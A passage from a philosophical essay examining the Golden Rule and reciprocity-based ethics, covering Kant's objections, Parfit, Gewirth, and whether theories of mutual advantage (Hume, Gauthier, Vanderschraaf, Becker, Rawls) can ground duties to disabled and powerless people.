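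Someone who considers only the effect of John's own hook would not care how many others want one. Someone who fears that John's hook will be the one that tips the fish population into collapse would object most when the number of people who want one is near the threshold, and less when it is so high that the fish would be destroyed anyway. Someone who imagines everyone feeling free to use the hook would object whenever the number is high enough to destroy the fish. Levine and colleagues report that the judgments fitted this last pattern and ruled out the other two. They also found evidence of such reasoning in children aged 4 to 11, whereas Kohlberg had thought it appeared only in adults, usually after training in philosophy.

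These results give little support to Hofstadter's or Drescher's reasoning, because the researchers made clear that the others would not use the hook and excluded participants who did not believe this. Participants who objected were closer to *Homo moralis*, who cares about an imagined world in which everyone acts alike, and were not predicting that others would choose as John did. But they were judging John and had no fish of their own to give up, whereas Hofstadter's friends had money at stake and most of them defected.

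The question "what if everyone felt free to do it?" also differs from the Golden Rule. John could imagine being any other person at the lake and find that one extra hook would not harm that person. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, instead compares the question with working out what everybody could agree to.

### Infants and animals

If the traveller finds an abandoned baby or an injured dog in the ditch instead of a man, Hofstadter's reasoning gives him no ground for stopping, because neither makes a decision about rescuing strangers that could match his.

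Drescher can add that the traveller was once an infant himself, and that adults who could have abandoned him faced a similar choice and cared for him. But the traveller knows he has already received that care, so he would be helping the foundling for the sake of a benefit he has. A traveller who would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem can reject that reason and leave the child where it is.

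The dog is in a worse position, since the traveller has never been a dog. If everyone who reasons as he does rescued dogs, he would gain nothing unless he already cared about them. He could describe his choice more broadly, as helping a creature in his power, and hope that anyone who has him in their power will do the same. That depends on how those others reason, and they may choose differently about whom to help. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who does not cooperate for superrational reasons, because each of them knows that the exclusion will never apply to her. Under that policy, neither the dog nor the fourteen friends who defected would get help.

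*Homo moralis* has no reason to rescue the dog either. Walking past saves the traveller some trouble, and he would be no worse off if everyone walked past injured dogs, so both parts of his calculation favour walking on, whatever *k* is. People who ask what would happen if everyone felt free to ignore injured dogs may count the dogs' suffering as a bad result. But then one dog's suffering is already bad, and they do not need to imagine everyone doing the same.

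Drescher's argument therefore gives the traveller a policy that serves his own goals, as Drescher accepts, rather than a duty to the foundling or the dog. The policy will often lead him to the same act as a duty would, but not if he learns that nobody else reasons as he does. He could then take the stranger's purse, although the stranger would have the same complaint against him.

Oesterheld gives an example of cooperation that harms an outsider. A group of sadists play a game in which the prize is hours spent torturing a slave, and each can give up some hours so that the others gain more. If they reason alike, they should all cooperate, and the slave will suffer for longer than if they had all been selfish. Unlike this reasoning, the Golden Rule would require each sadist to imagine being the slave.

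## Kant's objections and whether the rule yields duties

A sadist who imagines being his own slave will probably find a reason to free him, but that reason may not amount to a duty. Immanuel Kant denied that the Golden Rule could be the source of duties, mostly because what it requires seems to vary with what people want for themselves.

### Kant's footnote

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), gave the rule a single footnote. He quoted the opening of a Latin maxim, *quod tibi non vis fieri*, which tells people not to do to others what they would not want others to do to them. He called it trivial and said that it only follows from his own principle, with various limitations. It could not be a universal law, he argued, for these reasons:

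- It does not contain the ground of duties to oneself.
- It does not contain the ground of duties of love towards others, because many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from giving any.
- It does not contain the ground of the duties that people owe one another, because "the criminal would argue on this ground against the judge who punishes him".

The Latin maxim is the negative form of the rule. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012), a commentary on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, criticizes Parfit for treating the footnote as an attack on the positive form, which Kant never mentions and which may escape his objections. The paper is right about the text, but Kant's objections seem to apply to the positive form too, since it also covers only how to treat others. Under either form, a man who wants no help can conclude that he owes none, and a judge who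 would want to go free in the criminal's place seems to have a reason to free the criminal.

### The two formulas Kant preferred

Kant's own principle, the categorical imperative, has several formulas, two of which are relevant here. The formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal laws. A maxim is roughly the policy or intention behind an act. The formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

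Kant applies both the formula of universal law and the formula of humanity to a man who wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. If everyone in difficulty made false promises, nobody would believe them, so the man cannot conceive of his maxim as a universal law without contradiction. He would also be using the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot share the purpose of a promise designed to cheat him.

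Neither formula depends on whether the borrower would mind if somebody did this to him. *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012) describes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 1985 complaint that people tend to discuss such tests in terms of what somebody wants done. Kowalik explains Kant's dissatisfaction with the Golden Rule similarly in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be*. On this reading, Kant thought that our inclinations should conform to moral norms, so a moral formula cannot depend on whatever inclinations we have. A borrower who is willing for others to cheat him can pass Gensler's test but still fail Kant's.

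### Duties to oneself

One of Kant's examples is a well-off man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talent. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, but he thinks the man cannot will that everyone do so. A rational being, he argues, necessarily wills that all his abilities develop, because they are useful for all sorts of purposes.

The Golden Rule gives little guidance to a man who neglects his talent out of idleness. Neglecting it is not a way of treating someone else, and if he imagines another idle person with the same talent, he will probably be content for that person to stay idle.

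Parfit replied by changing the rule's wording. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* reports, from a draft of his book *On What Matters* (2011), that he replaced "others" with "everyone", so that the position of the person acting counts too. This corrects a real fault, because a woman who nurses her father day and night might think that the original rule always puts his comfort before her sleep. Parfit's wording requires her to consider her own exhaustion as well.

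The idle man can count himself among the people affected and still waste his talent, because he does not mind. Kant's duties to oneself bind people whether or not they mind, so no version of the rule that relies on willingness will produce them. The simplest reply is to concede this. Gensler never claimed that the rule covers all of morality, and many people doubt that anyone can have a duty to himself, since he could release himself from it whenever he liked.

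### A man who refuses all help

The second objection concerns people like Viktor, who is rich and healthy. He takes nothing from anyone and envies nobody, but he has decided never to help people in distress. Kant discusses a nearly identical case and tests the man's maxim as follows.

Viktor first imagines his maxim as a law of nature, so that nobody ever helps anybody. Kant finds no contradiction in such a world, and even thinks it might be better than one in which people chatter about benevolence and cheat each other when they can. Viktor then asks whether he can will that world. Kant says he cannot, because he may one day need help himself, and by his own law he would have robbed himself of all hope of getting it. The maxim therefore fails, though Kant thinks Viktor has only a "wide" duty when a maxim fails in this way, unlike the strict duty not to make false promises.

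Viktor's maxim would fail even if people rescued him after he had abandoned them. Kant's argument looks a little like an appeal to repayment, since it mentions help that Viktor may need, but Kant does not predict that people will abandon him in return.

Under Gensler's version of the Golden Rule, Viktor asks whether he is now willing for others to leave him in distress if he ever needs them. If he has ordinary wishes, he is unwilling, so he cannot consistently refuse all help to others. If he is so proud that he would sincerely rather die in a ditch than have a stranger pull him out, he passes the test, and he is the person Kant had in mind in the footnote.

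Kant's own test may not handle the proud man any better, since a man who wants no help seems able to will a world without it. Parfit raised this problem, and *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* answers that wanting help is not optional for humans. We have needs that we cannot always meet alone, even if we feel self-sufficient while we are well.

That is a good answer, but a defender of the Golden Rule can use it too. Under one of Parfit's revisions, we should treat others as we would *rationally* choose to be treated. Viktor then fails both tests if it is irrational to refuse a rope when drowning, and may pass both if refusing can be rational, so the universal-law formula has no clear advantage here.

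Kant's formula of humanity gives Viktor a reason to help others even if he never needs, wants or accepts help himself. Kant argues that if other people are ends in themselves, Viktor must share their purposes as far as possible. Leaving them alone is only a "negative" agreement with their humanity. The argument depends on Kant's claim that persons are ends in themselves, which Viktor may not accept.

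### The criminal and the judge

A judge is about to send a burglar to prison for two years. He tells her that she would not want anyone to lock her up, so by the Golden Rule she should let him go.

Walker and Walker, in *The Golden Rule Revisited*, reply on her behalf that she would not want anyone to imprison her unless she had committed a crime. As with Karl and Mia, her present wish about that case is what counts, and she may well think that she should go to prison if she ever becomes a burglar.

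The judge presumably thinks so because she already believes that burglars deserve prison, or that the public needs protection from them. Tapper quotes the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, who thought that the rule was never meant to teach people their first notions of justice and that nobody without such notions could apply it properly. The judge's example seems to support Whately, because a colleague who believed that nobody deserves prison could apply the same test as carefully as she did and release the burglar.

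Parfit's reply relies less on what the judge thinks people deserve. He took Kant to be attacking a rule that makes her consider one person's position at a time. Under Parfit's revised rule, she should treat people as she would rationally choose to be treated if she were going to be in *all* their positions and relevantly like them. She must then imagine both the burglar's two years in prison and the burglaries his neighbours would suffer if he went free. If prison would spare twenty families, she could rationally choose it.

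Parfit's reply answers the burglar's argument by giving the judge a reason to punish the guilty, but it doesn't give her a duty not to punish the innocent, which is a plain example of what people owe one another. Suppose an angry crowd will kill several people unless she convicts a man she knows to be innocent. If she imagines living through everyone's experiences, she may find that she would choose the conviction.

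A similar problem arises with debts, since Tapper's debtor would not mind going unpaid himself. It can also arise with honesty. Walker and Walker describe an example from the political philosopher Michael Sandel, in which your elderly mother asks how your brother is, and you know that he has been killed in an accident. Kant would have you tell her the truth, because her dignity requires it. Under the Golden Rule, you ask what you would want in her place, and some people would want to know while others would not.

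### Whether Kant's test does better

Kant's own test has trouble with strict duties as well. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) examines Kant's claim that acting on a maxim violates a strict duty if the maxim could not even be a universal law. False promising fits this claim, since universal false promising would destroy promises. But killing for gain does not, because many murderers would still succeed if everyone accepted the maxim of killing whenever it was profitable.

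The test can also condemn acts that are clearly right. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lie works because the police trust people who believe such lies are wrong. If everyone thought these lies were permissible, the police would believe nobody and the lies would fail, just as false promises would. The test does not distinguish between lying to save lives and lying to cheat a lender.

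Kant therefore has to rely more on the other question, whether we could rationally *will* that everyone acts in a certain way. Parfit thinks this question often works well, and works better than the Golden Rule when many people each do a tiny amount of harm. If John imagines being one of the others at the lake, he has little reason to give up his extra hook, but he could not rationally will that everyone use an extra hook and destroy the fish.

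The Golden Rule, however, is the better test when the people who do harm can never suffer it themselves. Suppose a white hotel owner during segregation turns away black guests. If he asks, "What if everyone did that?", he can answer that every hotel owner around him already does, and because he is white, he has never been refused a room. The Golden Rule requires him to imagine being turned away himself.

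The hotel owner could try to misuse that question too, by saying that he would not mind if black hotel owners turned away whites. According to Walker and Walker, Parfit answers in *On What Matters* that the owner has to imagine being in his guests' actual position and being like them in the relevant ways. Nearly every hotel in the region would then be closed to him, and being turned away from one would mean something quite different.

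*Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* defends Kant by describing the hotel owner's maxim more broadly, as taking advantage of people who are vulnerable in ways he is not. He could not will that as a universal law, because everybody is vulnerable in some way. This defense works if that really is his maxim, but he would describe his policy as keeping black people out of his hotel, and he would need some further reason to accept the less flattering description. Parfit grants that much else in Kant's moral theory condemns the owner.

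### Gewirth's repair

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to remove the rule's dependence on wishes altogether. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that every agent must accept the principle of generic consistency, which requires them to act in accord with the generic rights of all agents. These are rights to freedom and well-being, meaning the things people need in order to act at all, or with any general chance of success, whatever their purposes. They include life, health, food, freedom of action, enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour, and accurate information.

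Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, sets out a reconstruction that Gewirth himself endorsed, using two agents called Albert and Brenda. Suppose Albert is building a boat. Simplified a little, the argument runs:

1. Albert has chosen to build the boat, so he values having it enough to act.
2. If he needs something in order to build it, he ought to get or keep that thing, or else give up the boat.
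3. He needs freedom and well-being for this purpose and for any other he might have. So he must hold that he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to damage his own ability to act.
4. He cannot keep them if Brenda takes them away. So he must hold that she ought not to do so against his will, which means claiming a right to them.
5. He must claim this right simply because he is an agent. If he based it on being clever, he would have to admit that he would have no right if he were stupid, and he would still need freedom and well-being then.
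6. If being an agent is enough to give Albert the right, it is enough to give it to Brenda and to every other agent.

Albert asks what he must claim as someone who acts for purposes, not how he would like Brenda to treat him, so unusual tastes do not release him from the claim. By "must" Gewirth means that Albert would otherwise fail to understand what it is for him to be an agent. The argument tries to establish what agents have to accept, not that rights exist apart from this.

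If Gewirth's argument succeeds, it answers much of Kant's footnote. Gewirth argued that people also have a right to help in securing freedom and well-being when they cannot do it alone, so Viktor has a duty to help a drowning man even if he would be too proud to accept help himself. A criminal who attacks people interferes with their freedom and well-being, so the judge can restrain him to protect them.

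Gewirth's principle does not produce Kant's duties to oneself. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* explains that agents can waive their generic rights. The principle therefore allows a person to voluntarily injure or even kill herself, as long as she does not disproportionately harm others against their will. Kant's formula of humanity forbids this except to prevent an equal or greater harm.

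### From "I need" to "I have a right"

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose objection Beyleveld describes, accepted the final move from Albert to Brenda, since if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it is enough for everyone. But he denied that Albert has to claim a right at all.

Suppose Albert's boat sinks and he and Brenda reach a plank that can hold only one of them. Albert's need for the plank gives him a reason to hold on to it, but it doesn't give Brenda a reason to let him have it. He can fight for it while thinking that she does nothing wrong by fighting back. He won't grant her a right to push him off, but he can refuse without claiming a right of his own, because he need not think about rights at all. Williams added that if strong wants created rights, Albert would have to claim a right to everything he was trying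 to achieve, including the boat.

Beyleveld accepts all this as a reply to the argument Williams discussed, but says that argument was not Gewirth's. On Beyleveld's account, Albert must defend his freedom because he is an agent, as well as because he wants things, and Brenda must defend hers for the same reason. If Albert recognises that both requirements get their authority from the same fact, being an agent, he must treat hers as binding on him too. Beyleveld thinks this reasoning leads Albert to accept Brenda's rights without first claiming any for himself.

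This does not seem to close the gap. On the plank, Albert can agree that Brenda ought to defend her life and that her reason is exactly like his, but this only concerns what she ought to do. It follows that he ought to let go only if her reason is also a reason for him, which is what Williams doubted. Beyleveld would answer that requirements that come from agency alone must belong to every agent, and a reader who finds that convincing can accept the rest of the argument.

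A different objection, from the American Kantian Christine Korsgaard, was that even if consistency forced Albert to respect Brenda, it would give him only a duty to himself that happened to concern her. Beyleveld has a better reply here. Brenda can release Albert from the duty by consenting, and a duty she can cancel looks very much like one he owes to her.

### Utilitarians and people who do not exist yet

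People who accept the Golden Rule without Gewirth's repair have drawn very different moral theories from it. John Stuart Mill, in a passage Tapper quotes, said that doing as you would be done by and loving your neighbour "constitute the ideal perfection of utilitarian morality." Hare's method of role reversal also led him to utilitarianism.

Hare thought this was close to Kant. In *Five Girls on a Rock*, Gibbard (2012) says that most of Kant's followers regarded Hare as an oddball and his Kantianism as bogus, but suspects that Hare may have had a point. Parfit (2017) reaches a related conclusion, arguing that Kant's universal-law formula can work after two revisions. He thought the revised formula supports rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

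In his essay *The golden rule* (2014), Paul Christiano uses the rule to explain moral views he recognises as unusual. They are strongly consequentialist and quantitative, give priority to future generations, and attach great importance to bringing new people into existence. He connects these views to treating other people's preferences about coming into existence as he would treat his own.

The reasoning is that someone who is glad to be alive can imagine being a child a couple might have, and in that position would want the couple to have the child. Hare made a similar move from what we wish others to do to what we are glad they did. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, likewise thinks that creating someone with a wonderful life does something very significant for that person. He rejects the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favour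 of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

Role reversal is peculiar in this case because, if the couple decide against a child, there is nobody whose position they have ignored, whereas the traveller who walks past the ditch leaves an injured man there. Christiano acknowledges that the preferences of people who do not exist may cause problems for his view. The rule cannot settle the matter because it does not specify who the "others" are. Kowalik notes that its historical versions also leave this open, and that the same scriptures often exclude whole groups of people. Someone who includes possible people may think that having children is among the best things anyone can do, but an equally sincere person who applies the rule only to actual people need not agree.

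### One patient and five

The case of the surgeon with five dying patients and one healthy one is a good test of whether role reversal can produce a constraint. Suppose all six have an equally strong desire to live, and each survivor will have another forty years.

If the surgeon uses Hare's method, she acquires five strong preferences in favour of killing the healthy patient and one against, so she should kill him. Parfit's version gives the same answer. If she were going to live all six lives, she would rationally prefer the five patients' two hundred further years to the healthy patient's forty. She could also imagine having an equal chance of being any of the six. Her chance of survival would then be five in six if the surgeon kills the healthy patient and one in six if not.

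She might object that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons did this. That is a sensible reason not to kill, but it concerns results and doesn't apply if nobody will ever find out, whereas a constraint would still forbid the killing.

Gensler's version of the rule gives a less definite answer. A surgeon using it asks whether she is now willing for a surgeon to kill her if she is ever the healthy patient, and probably finds that she is not. But she should also ask whether she is willing to be left to die if she is ever one of the five. If she is unwilling to accept that either, she cannot consistently do anything until she changes her mind about one of them. She could come to accept that surgeons may let her die, because she thinks killing is worse than letting die, or that they may kill her to save five others. Both positions are consistent, and her choice between them depends on her view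 about killing, which she did not get from role reversal.

Asking what people could rationally consent to does not help much. Parfit compares two ways of saving five people. In the first, a woman called White is killed as a side effect, and in the second, she is killed as a means. Many people think only the second is wrong. But White has no reason to prefer the first, because she dies in both cases, and in the second her death at least does some good. If she could rationally consent to one, she could rationally consent to the other. Parfit also doubts that the five could rationally consent to being left to die. If they could not, a principle requiring everyone's rational consent would imply that we must kill White, which he admits many people would find hard to believe.

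Role reversal with everyone leaves out the constraint because it requires treating six lives as one. A person who lived all six would gain overall by losing forty years in one life and gaining two hundred in the others, but the healthy patient only loses, and nobody compensates him. Parfit conceded that his version of the Golden Rule may lead us to ignore this, and for that reason called it theoretically inferior to some of the other principles he considered.

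Kant's formula of humanity seems to protect the healthy patient more directly than the Golden Rule does, since the surgeon would be using him for his organs. Gibbard points out that Kant never forbade treating people as means, which we do whenever we ask for their help, but required us always to treat rational nature as an end. Gibbard then asks how letting the five die respects their humanity. A Kantian can reply that using someone and failing to save someone are different kinds of act. This is plausible, but it is the same belief about killing that the surgeon had to hold before applying the Golden Rule. Gewirth's principle needs a similar distinction, because it gives the healthy patient a right not to be killed and the five a right to help.

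### Form and content

Gensler's version of the Golden Rule is deontological in form. It forbids Carol to hide the faulty gearbox, regardless of the consequences, because she is unwilling for anyone to do the same to her. Hare's version differs because it requires people to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences.

Neither version of the rule is deontological in content. Kowalik quotes the twentieth-century philosopher William Blackstone, who held that accepting the rule means adopting "the moral point of view" but no specific moral code. Wattles similarly thought that the rule could not be the only axiom of an ethical system, because it cannot work in a "value vacuum". The surgeon's dilemma supports both views. Gewirth's principle would supply duties, but only for people who accept that needing freedom implies having a right to it.

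A person who already believes in a constraint can still use the rule to keep to it. Suppose the surgeon believes that nobody may kill one patient to save five, then learns that one of the five is her son. She may be tempted to make an exception. But if she asks whether she is willing to have another surgeon kill her to save *his* son, she will probably find that she is not.

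## Whether reciprocity excludes duties, rights and intrinsic worth

Some people think that basing morality on reciprocity is inconsistent with accepting a constraint like the surgeon's. They argue that reciprocity gives people reasons to treat others well only to the extent that others treat them well in return, whereas deontological principles apply regardless.

This argument depends mostly on the word "only", because reciprocity excludes a duty only if we also assume that duties have no other source. People in a village could repay favours and also refuse to murder strangers. Their custom of repaying favours gives them no reason either to spare a stranger or to kill him, so it is compatible with a separate duty not to murder.

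### Four questions about a duty

For any moral principle, we can ask what it requires, why, toward whom, and what releases a person from it. Suppose Priya lends Tom £200 and he promises to pay her back by June. In May she emigrates to New Zealand, and he knows he will never need her help again.

Tom clearly has to repay Priya. It is harder to say why he has to and what would end the duty. If he was going to repay her so that he could borrow from her again, he loses that reason when she boards the plane. But if he was going to do it because he gave her his word, he still owes her the money after she leaves, unless she tells him to keep it.

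Tom's duty therefore depends on Priya having lent him something, but not on what she will do for him. The claim that deontological principles bind "whatever the others return" does not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

### Creatures too weak to resist

The best case for exclusion comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. He supported this by imagining conditions in which they would do no good. In one, a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, may take any sword or shield he can reach, whoever owns it.

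Hume then imagined a species of creatures living among us who can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. We could not form a society with them, since a society requires some degree of equality. *Hume on Resentment* points out that this means equality in the power to make others feel one's resentment. The creatures have reason and feelings, as we do, and lack only this power.

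Hume recommends following general rules of justice, not tit for tat. In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, he says that single acts of justice often do harm at first, but that society benefits because people keep to the general rule. Taking the unconscious stranger's purse is therefore unjust on Hume's theory too, even though the stranger cannot retaliate. The rule protects the stranger, but not the creatures, because he belongs to a society whose members gain from having it.

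Hume's own applications of the idea are uncomfortable. He thought that animals were plainly in the creatures' position. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine the same about American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even humanity. He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but his answer was that women could usually break up this "severe tyranny" with their charm, not that women had a right to property all along.

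However, Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would still require us to treat the creatures gently. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2021 that Hume's critics underestimate such obligations. Hume wrote in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that fathers have a duty to care for their children and that a rich man has a moral obligation to share his surplus with people in need. Sugden thinks Hume considered the father's duty just as strict as a duty to repay a debt. On this reading, obligations of humanity and of justice come from different feelings, but one kind need not be weaker than the other.

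If Sugden is right, even Hume's theory leaves room for duties to the powerless, though it leaves no room for their rights. Hume says that neglecting people in misery is wrong because it proves we lack natural feelings of humanity. Any bystander could make that criticism of us. A deontologist would say that a creature we had treated cruelly also had a complaint of its own.

### People who cannot contribute

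The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier offered a more systematic theory of mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his theory, moral rules come from an agreement among rational bargainers who take no interest in one another's interests. They still keep their agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when they would gain by cheating. If Ana and Ben were like this and each could tell that the other was too, they would both leave full boxes at the crossroads on the last Saturday.

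Gauthier's theory therefore includes real constraints, but they hold only between people who can gain from one another's cooperation. He admitted that these constraints do not match all the "plain duties" of ordinary morality. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Gauthier did not think that this refuted him. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes his advice to trust theory over intuition. Gauthier says that a reader who finds the result offensive should ask how much that matters if morality has to fit within rational choice. But most people are more certain that they owe something to a disabled child than that morality has to fit within rational choice, so they could keep the intuition and reject the theory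 instead.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan described the underlying disagreement in his article *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). According to theories of justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to the benefits of cooperation have claims of justice. According to subject-centred theories, at least some rights rest on features of the person, such as her needs, that are unrelated to her ability to benefit or harm others.

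Buchanan also argued that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have arranged things. For example, an accountant who uses a wheelchair can contribute nothing to a firm whose only office is up two flights of stairs, but a great deal if the building has a lift. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz, 2012) quotes Buchanan's complaint that under justice as reciprocity we cannot even ask whether such arrangements are just, although they determine who counts as a contributor.

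A defender of mutual advantage can answer that the firm has a reason to install the lift if the accountant's work is worth more than the lift costs. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, accepts this but finds it "not so heartening", because the people already inside would decide by weighing their own costs and benefits.

Subject-centred theorists have to consider costs too. Buchanan and three colleagues later compared society to a family choosing a card game. If the family plays only games a small child can follow, the adults will soon tire of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) replies that a family can play several games, some of which include everybody. On a subject-centred theory, the child's interest in joining in counts from the start, even if she never makes the game better for anyone else.

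### Vanderschraaf's attempt to include everyone

Some defenders of mutual advantage think it need not exclude anyone. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the objection depends on a Contribution Requirement, under which only people who can and do contribute are owed a share of the benefits. He thinks this requirement is unnecessary because a society can withhold benefits from people who refuse to contribute and still give them to people who can't.

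He supports this with a game from his later book *Strategic Justice*, as described by Eriksson. In each round, people are paired at random. One person, the provider, has a good to divide. The other, the recipient, may be active or inactive, for example because of illness. An active recipient can reject a poor offer and destroy the whole good, but an inactive one can do nothing to stop the provider from keeping everything.

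Vanderschraaf's rule prevents this. A provider must give half to any innocent partner, active or not, and nothing to a guilty one. People become guilty by giving an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider, so a provider who cheats a sick partner gains once but loses in later rounds. Because everybody is sometimes inactive, people do better under this rule than they would if providers shared only with active partners. The rule benefits even someone who meets only inactive partners when he is the provider, as long as he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

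People who are inactive all their lives never cheat anyone, so they count as innocent and also receive half. Eriksson accepts that such a rule could work, but asks why self-interested people would choose it when a better one is available.

Suppose a village has 100 people, ten of whom can never work. Each of the other ninety bakes 10 loaves a day when well but is ill one day in ten, so together they bake an average of 810 loaves a day.

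| Who shares | Loaves for each of the ninety | Loaves for each of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 on nine days, 0 on the tenth | 0 |
| All 100 villagers | 8.1 every day | 8.1 every day |
| The ninety only | 9 every day | 0 |

The ninety may well prefer 8.1 loaves every day to going hungry one day in ten, so sharing with everybody can benefit all 100 villagers. Vanderschraaf wanted to establish this possibility. But the ninety do even better if they exclude the ten, and Eriksson points out that people can usually tell who is permanently and severely disabled. The threat of punishment does not solve the problem, because self-interested villagers have no reason to punish one another for refusing to feed the ten.

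Eriksson also considers whether the ten might contribute in some less obvious way. Some disabled people contribute a great deal, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did. Others might give love to the people who provide for them, but Eriksson thinks little good could come of a relationship in which one person's life depends on making the other feel loved. They might also contribute by obeying the law, but this would add little if they could do little damage by breaking it.

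Sugden explains more believably how the ten might come to be fed. He describes a sick fund like those some British workers ran before the welfare state. When one worker fell ill, the others took up a collection, and in Sugden's model anyone who refuses to give loses the right to be helped until he gives again. The fund remains stable if the workers treat a few people who can never give as permanently in good standing. Sugden denies that this arrangement is to everyone's mutual advantage, since no farmer would trade help at harvest with a man who could not help him. But he thinks that workers who already had a fund would find it inhumane to exclude people who, through no fault of their own, could not pay.

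This seems right about human beings, but it relies on humanity for what exchange could not provide. It is evidence that people can combine the two, but it doesn't show that exchange is enough.

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints: that mutual advantage cannot protect vulnerable people, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first complaint. Van Schoelandt concedes that no theory of mutual advantage can guarantee protection, and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. Many deontologists would disagree, because they think a right should protect people even when the local rules do not.

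Even a guarantee of benefits might not give vulnerable people a claim to them. Van Schoelandt notes that vulnerable people could receive benefits that the able owe only to one another. For instance, club members may owe it to their fellow members to be polite to guests, without the guests having any claim under the club's rules. The ten villagers could likewise be well fed but have no standing to complain if the bread stopped coming.

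Vanderschraaf has the opposite worry, that mutual advantage without a Contribution Requirement might be too inclusive, because it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. But a system of punishment can also exclude people, as it did with Axelrod's Greens and Blues. If a stable rule can include or exclude almost anyone, we cannot use stability alone to decide to whom we owe anything.

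### Becker's obligation to reciprocate

In *Reciprocity* (1986), the American philosopher Lawrence Becker treated reciprocity as a moral obligation in its own right. He held that we should return good for good in proportion to what we receive, repair the harm we do, and resist evil without doing evil in return. Someone who lived this way would be gentler than a tit-for-tat player. In a later encyclopedia article, also titled "Reciprocity", Becker acknowledges that most philosophers consider the obligation subsidiary to other principles and find it unproblematic only in fully voluntary transactions.

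In *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005), Becker applied his view to disabled people, aiming to convince even a "tough crowd" of selfish, hard-bargaining people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought they would agree to provide for disability because they know that they and the people they love are likely to need such help. This reasoning supports more than insurance against one's own accidents. A couple planning a family do not know whether their child will be disabled from birth, so they have a reason to want provision for people who will never be able to work.

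Becker hoped the tough crowd would count some aspects of psychological health as basic goods. According to the encyclopedia, this is doubtful, because they might care only about survival and physical comfort. Relying on love is also a problem, one that Eriksson raises against similar arguments. Most disabled children have loving parents, but the parents usually die first, and nobody else may care about the children as much.

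Becker's view can explain much of what able people owe, since every adult has received years of unearned care. But it does not explain every duty, because a man who had met only cruelty all his life would still wrong a stranger by robbing him.

*Reciprocity* can also mean a looser kind of fellowship. *Beneficence and Disability* (2018), which draws partly on Kant, recommends "reciprocal beneficence", in which disabled people and those who are currently able regard one another as members of a single community of vulnerable agents, where nobody has to earn a place by being useful. Able people should be ready to feel grateful for what disabled people can teach them about vulnerability.

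### Reciprocity as equal standing

Kant, the most famous deontologist, used reciprocity to define legal right. He argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), roughly, that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Force that stops someone from wrongly interfering with another person's freedom removes an obstacle to freedom, so the same law allows it. Strict right, the part of morality that others may enforce whatever a person's motives, can therefore be described as a fully reciprocal use of coercion that is consistent with everyone's freedom.

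A lender may ask a court to force a borrower to pay. The coercion is reciprocal because the same law would let the borrower force the lender to pay if their positions were reversed. The lender does not need to have repaid any loans himself. Kant also held that every human being has a right to freedom simply by being human, and that children have a right to their parents' care. When the children grow up, their parents cannot charge them for that care, although the children owe them gratitude.

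Kant allowed some duties to depend on how others behave. He wrote that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person gives an equal assurance of doing the same. He took this as a reason to set up a state that could give everyone that assurance, but he did not think it made people's right to freedom conditional.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality, which he understood as being moved by the general good, and mutual advantage, which he understood as everyone gaining compared with their present situation. A landowner in a very unjust country, for example, might lose most of his estate if the country became just. The reform would not be to his advantage, but it could still satisfy Rawls's idea of reciprocity, which compares people's shares with an equal division and not with what they already own. Rawls also rejected bargaining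 power as a basis for shares, writing in a passage quoted by Van Schoelandt that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

However, Rawls's theory has trouble accounting for people who cannot contribute. He asked which basic rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. But he assumed that everyone could cooperate fully throughout adult life, and left severe, permanent disabilities for legislators to address later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the people behind the veil therefore know that they are not severely disabled, so they have no self-interested reason to provide for people who are.

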